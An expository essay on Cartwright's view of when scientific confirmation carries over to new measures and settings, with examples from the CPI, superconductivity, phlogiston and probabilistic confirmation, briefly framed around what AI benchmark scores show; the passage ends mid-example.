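# Whether confirmation transfers to new measurement settings, and what follows for AI benchmarks

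## What it means for confirmation to transfer

In the philosophy of science, confirmation is the support that evidence gives a claim. It comes in degrees and need not amount to proof. A doctor who sees a drug lower blood pressure in a trial of middle-aged men has some confirmation that the drug works, and will probably be more willing to prescribe it to an older woman. The doctor is counting support gained in one situation as support in another, which is what it means for confirmation to transfer. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2020), in *Why Trust Science?*, argued that this step needs a defence whenever the concepts or measures have changed in a way that matters.

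Cartwright's argument is about principles, which are general scientific claims such as "People respond to incentives" and "Democracies do not go to war with democracies". Nobody can derive a prediction from a principle like these alone. To apply the democracy principle to history, a political scientist has to decide which states count as democracies and which armed clashes count as wars, find records of both, code them, and pick a statistical method. Deriving predictions from a principle takes background work of this kind, made up of concepts, measures, instruments, methods and assumptions. Cartwright calls it the "tangle" of science, an idea she later developed at book length with Hardie and colleagues in *The Tangle of Science*.

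A setting is a situation in which someone uses a principle or a test. It includes who or what they measure, how they measure it, and what they will use the result for. Giving the same people a new questionnaire therefore creates a new setting, and so does using the old questionnaire for a new purpose.

A measure is a procedure for assigning values to things, together with the concept those values represent. In 2019, for example, the United States counted a household of four as poor if its income was below $25,750 a year, while the British poverty line, according to Cartwright, was 60 percent of average household income. A recession that cut every income by the same proportion would raise the American count and leave the British one unchanged, though both are called measures of poverty. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) divides measurement into characterizing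 the concept, choosing a way to represent it (such as a yes-or-no category, a ranking or a number), and setting rules for assigning values to actual cases. On this account, validating a measure means showing that these three parts fit one another.

### Cartwright's claim and its footnote

When a principle has played an essential part in successful predictions across a variety of settings, scientists take those successes to confirm it. Cartwright accepts this, but argues that they confirm the principle as fleshed out by its background work, because a principle gets its meaning from the work in which people use it. For example, a researcher might count a state as a democracy if it holds elections that the opposition could win, and find no war between two such states in a century of records. The records would support the claim that democracies do not fight each other, but only as long as "democracy"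 means a state with such elections.

Cartwright concludes that the confirmation does not transfer to new settings where the background work is relevantly different, for instance where people have to understand the concepts differently or measure them in different ways. Not every difference is relevant. Suppose a second researcher counts a state as a democracy only if it also has a free press. Every state on the new list was already on the old one, so if no two states on the old list fought each other, no two on the new list did either. The record carries over, though with fewer pairs of states to support it. Now suppose the second researcher instead accepts any state where adults vote, whether or not the opposition could win. The principle is worded as before, but the new list includes states that the first researcher never treated as democracies, and nobody has checked whether those states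 fight one another.

She adds that people should be especially wary when parts of the background work were missing or faulty from the start, as when researchers relied on unvalidated concepts or on measures that nobody had sufficiently defended. A measure is unvalidated if people use it without adequate evidence that it measures what they say it measures. Support from such a measure is doubtful even in its original setting, unlike in the case of the two lists of democracies, where the support was solid in one setting and the problem was moving it to another.

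When confirmation does not transfer to a new setting, the principle may still hold there, but people can't cite its old successes as evidence that it does.

Cartwright says in a footnote that she does not deny that researchers could defend a transfer of confirmation when new measures come in, but they have to show that "the new measure identifies the same items as the old". In the democracy example, this might be quick. A researcher could apply both definitions to the same states in the same years and compare the lists. If the lists agree, the whole century of records still counts under the new definition. If they disagree about three states, the researcher can examine those three.

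Without the footnote, the claim would be almost unbelievable, since scientists revise definitions and replace instruments all the time and would have to start again after each change. With it, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to apply existing support to a new measure. They must show that the new measure matches the old one, and until they do, the support applies only to the old one. Cartwright calls producing and checking such ingredients business as usual for scientists, and her complaint is mostly that philosophers have paid this work little attention. The footnote deals only with new measures, but the sentence it is attached to also mentions concepts that people must understand differently, and she does not specify what a defence would look like for those.

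In a blunter earlier paper of hers, Bradburn and colleagues discussed the word "race" in medicine, which epidemiologists define by regional heritage that may go with disease risk, and geneticists by sets of genetic variants. "Different concepts may share the same name but are not equivalent", they wrote, and they concluded that results from one field cannot transfer to the other. This is compatible with the later footnote if the two fields really have built different concepts, so that a defence of sameness would fail. But they also noted that concepts built for one purpose, while fitting that purpose better, make it harder for knowledge to accumulate. Researchers are therefore often, and reasonably, drawn to broader concepts that fit less well, in the hope that results from one situation will be relevant to others.

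In *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, Cartwright opposed an ideal of exact science in which any warrant for a theory is automatically a warrant for whatever people want to do with the theory. She called this a "mechanical transfer of warrants" and found it an odd thing to want, because its aim is to get rid of judgement.

### The consumer price index

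Cartwright's most useful illustration involves no deep theory at all. The consumer price index, or CPI, is the best-known measure of inflation in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Frequently Asked Questions*, it measures the average change over time in the prices that consumers pay for a representative basket of goods and services. In its simplest form, the calculation takes the quantities that people bought in a base period, works out what they would cost at today's prices, and divides by what they cost then:

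index = Σ (base quantity × current price) ÷ Σ (base quantity × base price)

Suppose a price index tracks a basket of ten loaves of bread at $3 each and one bus pass at $70, for a total of $100. If bread rises to $3.30 and the pass stays at $70, the basket costs $103, and the index shows 3 percent inflation. A household that walks everywhere and spends its whole $100 on bread faces 10 percent inflation. The index is still correct, because it measures an average, and the Bureau tells readers that it may not match their own experience.

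People use this one number for many purposes. In *Methodology and Expert Judgement in Evidence-Based Policy*, the philosopher of economics Julian Reiss lists among them adjusting public benefits, private contracts, government bonds and income tax brackets, calculating real economic output, and guiding the Federal Reserve. He argues that an index can be correct only for a particular purpose. A fixed-basket index measures how much more income a person needs to buy the same goods as before. A cost-of-living index, as economists use the term, measures how much more the person needs to reach the same level of "utility", roughly the same satisfaction, allowing for switches to cheaper goods. In ordinary speech, "the cost of living" may also mean the cost of meeting basic needs. Choosing among these is partly a decision about what society owes to whom, and Reiss thinks price data cannot settle it.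 The National Academies also warned in *At What Price?* (2002), a report on the design of such indexes, that an index good for one purpose will not always be good for another.

One purpose is to protect veterans. The aim of a 2026 bill, according to Senator John Boozman's press release *Boozman, Moran, Blumenthal Introduce Veterans Cost-of-Living Increase Legislation*, is to make benefits keep pace with inflation and reflect changes in the everyday cost of living. Cartwright grants that the CPI may estimate the average rise in the price of its basket reasonably well, but she denies that adjusting benefits by it will keep a veteran's standard of living the same from year to year. Her reason, which she credits to Reiss, is that veterans living on benefits often have little access to the large suburban stores whose lower prices bring the index down.

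That reason needs some revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* handbook explains that the index tracks price changes, each measured as the ratio of an item's current price to its earlier price. A store that is always 20 percent cheaper than its rivals does not lower the index merely by being cheap. A cheaper store lowers it if its prices rise more slowly than its rivals' prices, or if statisticians count a shopper's move to that store as a fall in price. In 1996 a panel of economists led by Michael Boskin told the Senate Finance Committee that the CPI overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. They attributed 0.1 points of this to the index's failure to capture savings from new kinds of outlet, such as discounters. Correcting the index by counting moves to discounters as price cuts would suit households that had made the move, but it would shortchange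 a veteran who could not get to a discounter.

The index that the government actually uses has a plainer mismatch. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Veterans and Survivors Pension and Parents' Dependency and Indemnity Compensation Cost-of-Living Adjustments* notice ties the rise in veterans' pensions to the rise in Social Security benefits, which was 2.8 percent from December 2025. *Retirees, Veterans to Get 2.8% COLA in 2026*, from the National Guard Association of the United States, reports that veterans on disability got the same increase, which the Social Security Administration calculates from a version of the CPI called the CPI-W. The CPI-W is based on the spending of households that get at least half their income from clerical or wage-earning jobs, about 30 percent of the population. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says the index excludes households with no one in the labor force.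 A veteran who lives mainly on benefits is therefore outside the group whose purchases determine the weights.

The costs of such households might rise faster or more slowly than the index, so someone would have to measure them before concluding from this that the adjustment is too small. If, for example, a veteran's costs rose by 3.3 percent a year and benefits by 2.8 percent, then after ten years the benefits would buy nearly 5 percent less than at the start.

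The veterans' case applies the same measure to different people for a different purpose. Cartwright's claim about transfer most directly describes a measure that changes while keeping its name, which has also happened to the CPI. In January 1999 the Bureau began to average prices within most item categories by a geometric mean, to allow for shoppers who switch to whatever has become relatively cheaper. Suppose two varieties of apple cost $1 each and one doubles in price. A fixed basket with one of each goes from $2 to $3, a rise of 50 percent. The geometric mean of the two price ratios, 2 and 1, is about 1.41, a rise of 41 percent. If an economist had found support in the older figures for the principle that, other things being equal, printing money causes inflation, that support would not automatically count towards a claim about the newer figures. The economist would first have to show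 that the change of formula made no difference to the result, or correct for it. Reiss argues more generally that a serious bias in measured inflation would force economists to reconsider much of what they believe about income, growth and productivity, because they use a price index to adjust so many of their quantities.

Cartwright calls the underlying question "Reliable for what?" An economist asked whether the CPI is reliable can only say that it depends on the use, but can investigate whether it is reliable for estimating the average price rise of a given basket, or for holding a disabled veteran's standard of living steady. People sometimes discover only afterwards that they answered one question but relied on the answer to another. Cartwright cites the Vajont dam in the Italian Dolomites, whose engineers had concentrated on whether the dam would stand. It held when a landslide fell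 into the reservoir, but the water that went over the top destroyed a town.

People can also lose sight of a measure's purpose over the years. Grewal, Reddy and Shah (2026), in *The Hidden Politics of Affordability*, argue that the CPI's original aim was to capture changes in what people need to live in "decency and health", and that most recent revisions have failed to serve it. They say the more sophisticated technical approach made it harder to see that building a price index always involves value judgements.

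### Tests of AI models

Unlike prices, much of what people want to know about a mind, or about a machine that does some of the same work, is a construct. A construct is an attribute, such as reasoning ability, that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from test results. The usual test for AI models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A capability is what a model can do across a range of tasks, not just its score on one set of them.

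Suppose a model scores well on a benchmark of reasoning problems. What can we conclude about how it will do on other tasks, for other users, in a setting where nobody has checked what the score measures?

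## What a successful prediction confirms

Cartwright gives several arguments that a successful prediction confirms a principle only together with its background work. Some are much older than her paper, and some are stronger than others.

### Predictions need help

The oldest argument was originally about failed predictions. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics never tests one hypothesis alone, because the physicist also relies on theories about the instruments and assumptions about the set-up. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended this argument to all knowledge in 1951, and philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Suppose a principle H and some auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation E. If E does not occur, H and A cannot both be true, but logic does not determine which to give up.

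Astronomers have resolved failed predictions both by changing a background assumption and by replacing a theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's law of gravity implied, they kept the law and dropped the assumption that they knew of every large planet. In 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they again searched for an unknown planet, which they had already named Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and astronomers could account for Mercury's orbit only after Einstein replaced Newton's law.

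Successful predictions raise a similar problem. H and A jointly implied E, so E seems to confirm them as a pair, but H may still have gained support that holds in other settings. When a lamp lights up, that is evidence that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. It is then reasonable to expect the bulb to light in another lamp, even though nobody has tested it outside a lamp. Working out how much support each part gets requires a probability model. Cartwright's conclusion also requires a reason to think that a principle, unlike a bulb, may not remain the same principle when people apply it in a new setting.

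### One kink, two explanations

She next argues that whether a fact is evidence at all depends on background assumptions. She had set this out in "Evidence, Argument and Prediction", her essay in Karakostas and Dieks (2013), *EPSA11 Perspectives and Foundational Problems in Philosophy of Science*. On her account, a fact is evidence for a hypothesis only relative to a valid argument whose premises are all true and include that fact. Relative to a different argument, the same fact may have no bearing on the hypothesis.

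She takes her main example from Di Bucchianico's (2009) thesis, *Modelling high temperature superconductivity*, which draws on interviews with physicists. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance. In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the crystal lattice, called phonons, bind electrons into pairs. Some copper oxides superconduct at much higher temperatures, and physicists have argued for nearly four decades about what pairs the electrons in them. One camp favoured phonons and another magnetic excitations.

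Both camps appealed to the same feature of the copper oxides, a kink in the plot of their electrons' energy against momentum. Physicists make this plot by shining light on a crystal and recording the energy and angle of the electrons that come out. The kink is an abrupt change of slope, which means that the electrons' velocity changes suddenly at a certain energy. The usual explanation is that the electrons interact with some vibration or excitation of about that energy. Cartwright dates the result to 2002, but both camps were circulating papers on it by February 2001.

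In *Evidence for Ubiquitous Strong Electron-Phonon Coupling in High Temperature Superconductors*, Lanzara, Bogdanov and colleagues reported the kink in three families of copper oxides. They said the magnetic excitation does not exist in one of these families. They also saw the kink well above the temperature at which superconductivity begins, and in one sample at six times that temperature. In samples of that kind, the magnetic excitation appears only when the material becomes superconducting. They concluded that phonons were the only possible candidate, and noted that a known stretching vibration of the oxygen atoms has about the right energy.

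Johnson, Valla and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *On the Doping and Temperature Dependence of the Mass Enhancement*. They studied one of the same materials at different levels of doping, changing its chemistry to alter the number of mobile charges. They subtracted the bend in the normal state from the bend in the superconducting state. In samples with few added charges, the energy of the remainder rose and fell with the temperature at which superconductivity sets in, much as the energy of the magnetic excitation does. The remainder also faded on warming in almost the same way as the excitation. Phonon energies hardly depend on doping, so phonons looked like a poor explanation.

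The subtraction makes sense only if there are two effects, one that is always present and one that appears on cooling. In that case, a kink in the normal state is no objection to the magnetic explanation. Lanzara and colleagues thought there was one effect, which heat gradually blurs, and they objected to giving it two origins. If there is only one effect, a kink in the normal state nearly refutes the magnetic explanation.

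Cartwright is nearly right that both camps agreed the data were correct. Both accepted that there was a kink, but Lanzara and colleagues argued that some earlier measurements, which the magnetic camp's calculations seemed to reproduce, were confounded by an extra periodic structure in the crystals. Di Bucchianico adds that the camps' standards of evidence were ambiguous, so each could claim that its own account fit the facts and deny that its opponents' did.

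Evidence that depends on assumptions is not arbitrary, though, because people can test the assumptions too. In *Electron-phonon interaction alone does not explain the photoemission kink in cuprate superconductors*, Giustino, Cohen and Louie (2007) calculated that the effect of phonons was almost ten times too small to explain the kink, and ruled them out as the cause in one of the materials that supporters of the phonon explanation had used. But calculations like this one left out magnetism. When Wang, Engel and colleagues (2026) included it for a related copper oxide, in *Rotational Phonons Activated by Magnetism as a Key Ingredient of Cuprate Physics*, the coupling to phonons came out about five times stronger, enough to produce kinks. They also cite newer measurements in which the kinks barely change with temperature or doping, which is hard to explain by magnetism alone.

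It is still unsettled whether phonons or magnetism cause the kink. Liu and Li (2025), in *Interplay between antiferromagnetic spin fluctuation and electron-phonon coupling*, found that either mechanism can produce a related feature of the spectrum that looks very similar. They distinguished the two by the feature's sudden weakening at a particular level of doping, which they attribute mainly to magnetism. Even if phonons do cause the kink, they may not do so in the way that the 2001 claim or its opponents had in mind. In the calculation by Wang and colleagues, the coupling in the relevant range comes mostly from rotating oxygen atoms, and only when the material is magnetic. The "breathing" vibrations, a kind of stretching that many physicists had held responsible, contribute almost nothing.

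### When the same sentence makes a different claim

Cartwright's third argument draws on the view, which she traces to Wittgenstein, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, that a claim gets its meaning from how people use it and what they infer from it. If those practices change enough, the same words may make a different claim, in which case the earlier successful predictions confirmed the original claim rather than the new one.

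Her example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists in the mid-eighteenth century thought metals and fuels contained and released when they burned. They believed that a burning metal lost its phlogiston and left a dull powder, the calx. To get the metal back, they heated the calx with charcoal, which they considered rich in phlogiston, and this worked. Chemists today say instead that the metal takes up oxygen when it burns, and that the carbon in the charcoal removes the oxygen from the calx.

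The philosopher Hasok Chang maintains that the claims essential to phlogiston theory's successes are true, because he thinks usefulness is the only workable account of truth. *Why Trust Science?* leaves open whether they are true. Cartwright argues that even if they are, nobody can move them from the old practice into current chemistry, which has no resources for using them. In current chemistry, "Metals contain phlogiston" would no longer be the same claim that worked in the old practice.

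Even at the time, "metals contain phlogiston" was hardly a single claim. *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston* (Kim 2008) distinguishes an operational, a theoretical and a philosophical identity of phlogiston, which French chemists had developed in different contexts and joined under one name. According to *Scientific Rationality* (Hricko 2017), a number of prominent phlogiston theorists had identified phlogiston with hydrogen by the late eighteenth century. On that reading, the claim means that metals contain hydrogen, which is false of ordinary metals and is not what made the charcoal recipe work.

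Yet the recipe, "heat this powder with charcoal and you get metal", survived whole, because anyone can state it without mentioning phlogiston. Some of the theory may have survived too. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that phlogiston theory described part of the world's causal structure correctly. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, has a more general result about two different theories that both succeed in the same domain. Under conditions he considers natural, the older theory contains expressions that were responsible for its success and correspond, in that domain, to expressions of the newer one. For instance, "losing phlogiston" corresponds roughly to what chemists now call oxidation.

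So a change of theory can leave some support intact. But someone had to work out the correspondence, and it holds for only some expressions. Cartwright calls for the same kind of work in the footnote about new measures. The argument from meaning is strongest when nobody has done this work and people rely on the shared word instead.

### Support from outside the predictions

Much of the support for a scientific product comes from work that does not look like a test of it. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) is a score that United States probation officers use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp defended it in 2016 as an accurate and racially unbiased predictor. *Why Trust Science?* singles out two items from the supporting work they cited. First, officers must complete training and certification, after which they show high rates of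 agreement in scoring. Second, a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending for Black and White offenders.

Cartwright's claim that these are neither confirming instances nor assumptions for deriving them is debatable. To predict that a man with a high score will probably be arrested again, someone has to assume that the officer scored him properly, and agreement between officers is evidence for that assumption. The comparison of groups also looks like a set of confirming instances. If 30 percent of the people with a certain score reoffend in each group, that is an instance of the claim that the score means the same thing for both.

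The agreement between officers was found among particular people with particular training. An agency that adopted the score but let untrained staff fill in the form would have the same formula and the same published record of predictions, but it could not count on the same agreement. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since two officers who learned the same mistake will agree. Cartwright does not endorse the PCRA, and says only that missing support of this kind should raise a red flag.

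### The honest limestone

The engineers of the Vajont dam did not study the rock in depth, which they considered unnecessary because the rock around the reservoir showed no visible cause for concern. Cartwright, following Pierluigi Barrotta and Eleonora Montuschi, reports that the chief engineer thought the region's rocks were generally very good. He wrote that "Limestone is honest because it reveals its flaws on its surface". Local people knew of large limestone landslides further up the valley. In 1963, a landslide sent water over the dam and killed about 2,000 people.

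Cartwright calls the engineer's principle well supported, and it may have been for limestone in general. But the principle is stated without "all" or "most", like "birds fly". People accept such sentences while knowing they have exceptions, so support for the general principle doesn't settle whether a particular case is an exception.

Neither the definition of limestone nor the way of inspecting it had changed at Vajont, so the disaster is weak evidence for Cartwright's claim about changed concepts and measures. It is good evidence that support for a generalization does not cancel specific evidence against it. Cartwright also holds that how much support people need depends on what happens if they are wrong. Because there was a town below the dam, the engineers needed a geological study even if the principle was usually reliable.

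### Does the argument prove too much?

No two uses of a principle share all their background work. Instruments age, staff change, and the date is always different. If success confirmed a principle only together with its entire background, confirmation would never transfer, even to the same laboratory a week later. Cartwright avoids this by saying that the background must be *relevantly* different to block transfer, so her argument depends heavily on which differences count as relevant.

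One way to resist the slide is to show that evidence can support a single hypothesis and not just a whole theory. Clark Glymour's bootstrapping theory of confirmation, from his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*, does this. Roughly, data support a hypothesis if, with the help of background theory, they let us calculate an instance of it, and if other possible data would have given a counterexample. Take the law that for a sealed sample of gas, pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature:

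P × V = k × T

Suppose the gas is at a pressure of 100 kilopascals, a volume of 2 litres and a temperature of 300 kelvin. Then k is 200/300, or about 0.67. If the gas is then compressed to 1 litre at 330 kelvin, the pressure should be 220 kilopascals. A reading of 220 is an instance of the law, while 250 would be a counterexample. The method is called "bootstrapping" because the law is used to calculate the constant for its own test, but the law could still have failed that test.

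If we add a claim about the Moon's core to the gas law, the pair still implies a reading of 220. But nobody can calculate anything about the Moon from the gas, so the added claim gets no support. Glymour can therefore identify which claims a successful prediction supports, and it need not support all of them. This support still depends on background assumptions, since a faulty gauge would spoil the calculation. Cartwright compares his theory with her own in her essay in Karakostas and Dieks. Glymour gets from the data to an instance of the hypothesis, then uses inductive rules to get from the instance to the hypothesis. Cartwright wants people to state the assumption that justifies this second step, so that others can check it.

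Her caution seems least plausible in physics. Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, applied it even to Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. She borrowed the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote swept by the wind across a square in Vienna. Mechanics has a model of gravity's pull on the note but no good model of the wind's effect. Most people assume that the wind exerts some complicated force and that the law still holds. Cartwright replied that the successes of mechanics support the law in situations that mechanics can model, and leave open whether it holds in all others. She argued that aeroplanes are not a counterexample, because engineers build them to fit the models that work.

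Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, answered that this comes close to believing laws only where someone has shown that they hold, which he called "a flat unwillingness to induce anything at all". His best example is the hydrogen atom, for which physicists can exactly solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. The energy levels they get match the light that hydrogen emits. A hydrogen atom in a laboratory instrument is much the same as one floating in a living room, so if a mathematical law governs the first, the simplest hypothesis is that it also governs the second. Defenders of universal laws don't need to provide an explicit quantum model of, say, the inside of a car engine to justify believing that the law holds there.

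Hoefer is persuasive about hydrogen, but he thinks quantum mechanics is false, though close to the truth in some domains, and that physicists have yet to find the universal laws he believes in. He says that if physics had no better theories to come, Cartwright's view would be the more accurate one. So existing successes support the claim that some mathematical law holds everywhere more strongly than they support using any present equation where nobody has checked it.

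In her reply, which follows Hoefer's chapter, Cartwright said that a theory holds, roughly, wherever its concepts can correctly describe all the relevant features of the situation, inside or outside the laboratory. Hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences, and she doubted that quantum mechanics can represent all those influences.

### Which differences are relevant

Cartwright's most usable rule comes from a 2000 paper that Hoefer quotes. If all of a theory's successes lie inside a clear boundary, and there are good reasons to think the boundary might matter, people should not extend the theory past it without a compelling reason. This rule doesn't prevent a laboratory from extending a theory to next week. All of the laboratory's past successes lie before next Monday, which is a clear boundary, but nobody has a good reason to think that it matters.

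John Norton's material theory of induction (2003) gives a plausible account of where such reasons come from. Norton denies that there are universal rules for good induction. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, but if a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we learn almost nothing about other wax. The two arguments have the same form, but samples of one element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. A fact about the subject matter justifies the induction, and someone who does not know that fact cannot tell which argument is good.

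People learned the fact about elements by induction too, so that earlier induction also needs to be justified. Cartwright accepts this for her own theory and borrows Neurath's image of sailors repairing their boat at sea, who always have to trust some planks while they replace others.

In some cases it is possible to say exactly what a relevant difference would be. Cartwright's essay in Karakostas and Dieks considers a randomized trial, in which researchers assign people to a treatment by chance. Suppose the outcome y for each person i follows the rule

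y(i) = a + b(i) × x(i) + z(i)

where a is a constant, x is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for people who do not, and z covers unrelated causes. The term b(i) is the treatment's effect on that person, which depends on other things that the treatment needs in order to work. In an ideal trial, the average difference between the two groups is the average of b.

Suppose a homework scheme raises test scores by 10 points for pupils with a quiet place to work and does nothing for the rest. If 80 percent of the pupils in a trial have a quiet place, the average gain will be 8 points. In a school where 20 percent have one, it will be 2 points. The rule is the same in both places, so the finding that the scheme helps some pupils carries over, but the average gain changes with the share of pupils who have a quiet place to work. The uniforms are also a different colour, but that does not affect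 the average gain.

The same test works for concepts. "Hydrogen" is like bismuth because it refers to things that are alike in ways physicists understand well. "Democracy", "poverty" and "risk of reoffending" are more like wax, because what counts as an instance depends partly on decisions that people make and later revise. It is reasonable to presume transfer for concepts like hydrogen until someone gives a reason against it, but for concepts like democracy, anyone who claims transfer should have to show that the new cases resemble the old ones in the respects that matter.

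### Virtuous tangles and their critics

*The Tangle of Science* (2022) tries to specify when background work is good enough to rely on. It calls a tangle "virtuous" if it is rich, entangled and long-tailed. A rich tangle contains many different kinds of work. The parts of an entangled one bear on each other and on the purpose at hand. The parts of a long-tailed one are also used in distant areas of science, where they face other tests. For instance, the photoemission method behind the kink has a long tail because physicists had also used it on simpler materials such as beryllium, where they could recognize the effect of phonons.

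These conditions help with the worry that a tangle might be just a set of beliefs that agree with each other. A closed set of ideas can be coherent and still wrong, but it will not have a long tail. This account does not claim that a virtuous tangle guarantees success.

However, a long tail is valuable only if support transfers from one setting to another. Photoemission's record with beryllium supports beliefs about what it shows in copper oxides only if that record also counts for copper oxides, where electrons interact much more strongly. Lanzara and colleagues appealed to the resemblance between the two materials, but Johnson and colleagues doubted that the usual methods for simple metals were appropriate for copper oxides at all. So the book's account cannot replace transfer, because it relies on many smaller transfers, each of which may need its own defence.

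A philosopher who reviewed the book, and was broadly sympathetic to it, doubted that people can identify in time the constraints that matter. A constraint may be urgent and relevant even if no scientist had reason to think of it beforehand, just as doctors may realize only later that a minor symptom was a sign of a rare disease. At Vajont, the engineers neglected available evidence of earlier landslides, so it is not the best example of this problem.

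Cartwright's 1994 paper has a better example. Pulses of light can travel long distances down an optical fibre without spreading out, but only if the fibre's design suits the power and frequency of the laser. When researchers first tested the idea in 1980, the fibres and lasers that were readily available happened to suit each other. Someone who knew only the successes might have concluded that pulses keep their shape in any good fibre. It took a more general theory of light and matter to show the conditions under which they do. This counts in Hoefer's favour, since people often learn which differences are relevant from broad theories.

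The reviewer described the difficulty as a complaint about the human condition more than about the book, but it still limits what a defence of transfer can achieve. People can check the differences they know about, and trying the principle on a few cases in the new setting may reveal one they missed, but they cannot show that no unknown difference remains.

Another reviewer, who was mostly convinced, noticed that the book never mentions replication, even in its index. In recent years many published findings have failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the work. A possible reply is that reliability belongs to whole tangles, not to single findings with their own statistics. The reviewer partly agreed, but pointed out that the book recommends using pieces of one tangle in others, and a piece that fails to replicate is no use anywhere else.

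This reviewer also thought the book too optimistic about institutions. Scientists are under pressure to produce striking results, and some cut corners. The careers of the people who produce the supporting work may depend on its looking good. The PCRA's rater agreement, for example, is only as trustworthy as the organization that runs the certification and reports the results.

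## How doubt about a measure reduces support

Philosophers mostly use probabilities to work out how much support a successful prediction gives a principle, and how much of that support carries over to a new setting. P(H) is the probability of a claim H before the evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) is its probability given E. On the most common account, E confirms H if P(H | E) is higher than P(H).

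### Support for a whole may not reach its parts

Two fair coins are tossed. E is the claim that the first lands heads, and X is the claim that the second does. Each has probability 0.5, and the coins are independent, so "E and X" has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Learning E raises the probability of "E and X" to 0.5, because only the second coin is still in doubt, but the probability of X stays at 0.5.

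The same can happen with a principle. "Democracies do not fight each other, on the old definition or the new one" combines two claims, one for each definition. A century of peace between states that count as democracies on the old definition makes the combined claim more probable, even if that record is no evidence about the states that only the new definition includes.

In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed the special consequence condition, which says that evidence confirming a hypothesis must also confirm whatever follows from it. Rudolf Carnap showed that the condition fails if confirming a claim means raising its probability, and Earman and Salmon retell his example in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* (1992). Ten people with equal chances of winning enter a chess tournament. Two junior men and three senior women come from out of town. The locals are one junior man,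 two junior women and two senior men. Learning that a woman won raises the probability that an out-of-towner won from 0.5 to 0.6. But it lowers the probability that an out-of-towner or a senior won from 0.7 to 0.6, even though this claim follows from the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) points out that Hempel's condition does hold if confirming a claim means making it highly probable, because whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim. But a prediction can be highly probable given some evidence even if that evidence did not raise its probability. To find out what old successes contribute to a new prediction, we have to look at how much they raise its probability.

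The encyclopedia also describes a case where evidence supports a generalization but may count against its next instance. If a company's revenue grows, its whole sector may be growing, or the company may have taken customers from a competitor. For example, suppose a sector has two firms, with a probability of 0.2 that both grew, 0.4 that only the first did, and 0.4 that only the second did. Learning that the first firm grew raises the probability of "every firm in the sector grew" from 0.2 to 0.33, but lowers the probability of "the second firm grew" from 0.6 to 0.33.

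Gemes, in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, calls what happens with the coins "content-cutting". The evidence entails part of the hypothesis, so less of it remains in doubt, but the rest may be no more probable than before. "Real confirmation" raises the probability of the hypothesis and of every part of its content. For example, the hypothesis that the first of two dice landed even and the second odd has probability 1/4. Learning that the first die showed a six raises this to 1/2, by content-cutting alone. Learning also that the second showed a one, a three or a six raises it to 2/3. Together, these facts really confirm the hypothesis, because they also raise the probability that the second die landed odd, from 1/2 to 2/3.

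This depends on what counts as a part of H. If every logical consequence counts, then "H or not E" is a part, and learning E always lowers its probability unless E makes H certain. In the coin example, learning that the first coin landed heads lowers the probability of "both landed heads, or the first landed tails" from 0.75 to 0.5. In 1983 Karl Popper and David Miller argued that "H or not E" is the part of H that goes beyond the evidence, so a rise in the probability of H is never genuine inductive support. Richard Jeffrey objected that they had picked the wrong part. If H covers all cases and E covers the first hundred, the claim about the remaining cases is the part that goes beyond the evidence. Gemes's definition of content excludes disjunctions like Popper and Miller's.

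Gemes grants that we cannot tell from the definition alone which evidence confirms which claims. That depends on the probabilities, which people have to justify from what they know of the subject.

### When support passes along a chain

In a transfer, old evidence supports a principle, and the principle supports a new prediction. Support does not always pass along such a chain. Learning that a card is a heart raises the probability that it is red, and learning only that a card is red raises the probability that it is a diamond, but a heart cannot be a diamond.

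Tomoji Shogenji proved in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) that support does pass along if the middle claim "screens off" the first from the last. This means that once someone knows whether the middle claim is true, the first makes no further difference to the last. It fails with the cards, because someone who knows that the card is red still learns a lot from hearing that it is a heart. Let O be the old evidence, H the principle and N the new prediction. If H screens off O from N, then

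P(N | O) − P(N) = [P(H | O) − P(H)] × [P(N | H) − P(N | not H)]

The first bracket is how much the old evidence raises the probability of the principle. The second is how much the probability of the prediction depends on whether the principle is true. If either is zero, no confirmation transfers to the prediction.

Roche argues in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* that a weaker condition is enough for support to transfer. The old evidence may further affect the probability of the prediction, as long as it never lowers it, whether the principle is true or false. The probability of the prediction then rises by at least as much as the formula gives. Suppose the Dalai Lama tells someone, in Hindi, that he lives in India. His statement supports the claim that he lives in India, which makes it more likely that he speaks Hindi, and his use of Hindi is further evidence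 that he does. Roche also gives a case where support transfers even though the weaker condition fails, so its failure does not prove that nothing transfers.

### A transfer with numbers

Take the principle that losing sleep impairs attention. Suppose results from a laboratory reaction-time test raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. A company now wants to measure attention with a phone game, and predicts that tired drivers will score lower than rested ones. Let v be the probability that the game is sound, meaning that it tracks the same attribute as the laboratory test.

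The remaining numbers are invented too. If the game is sound, the probability that tired drivers score lower is 0.9 if the principle is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the game is unsound, the probability is 0.3 either way.

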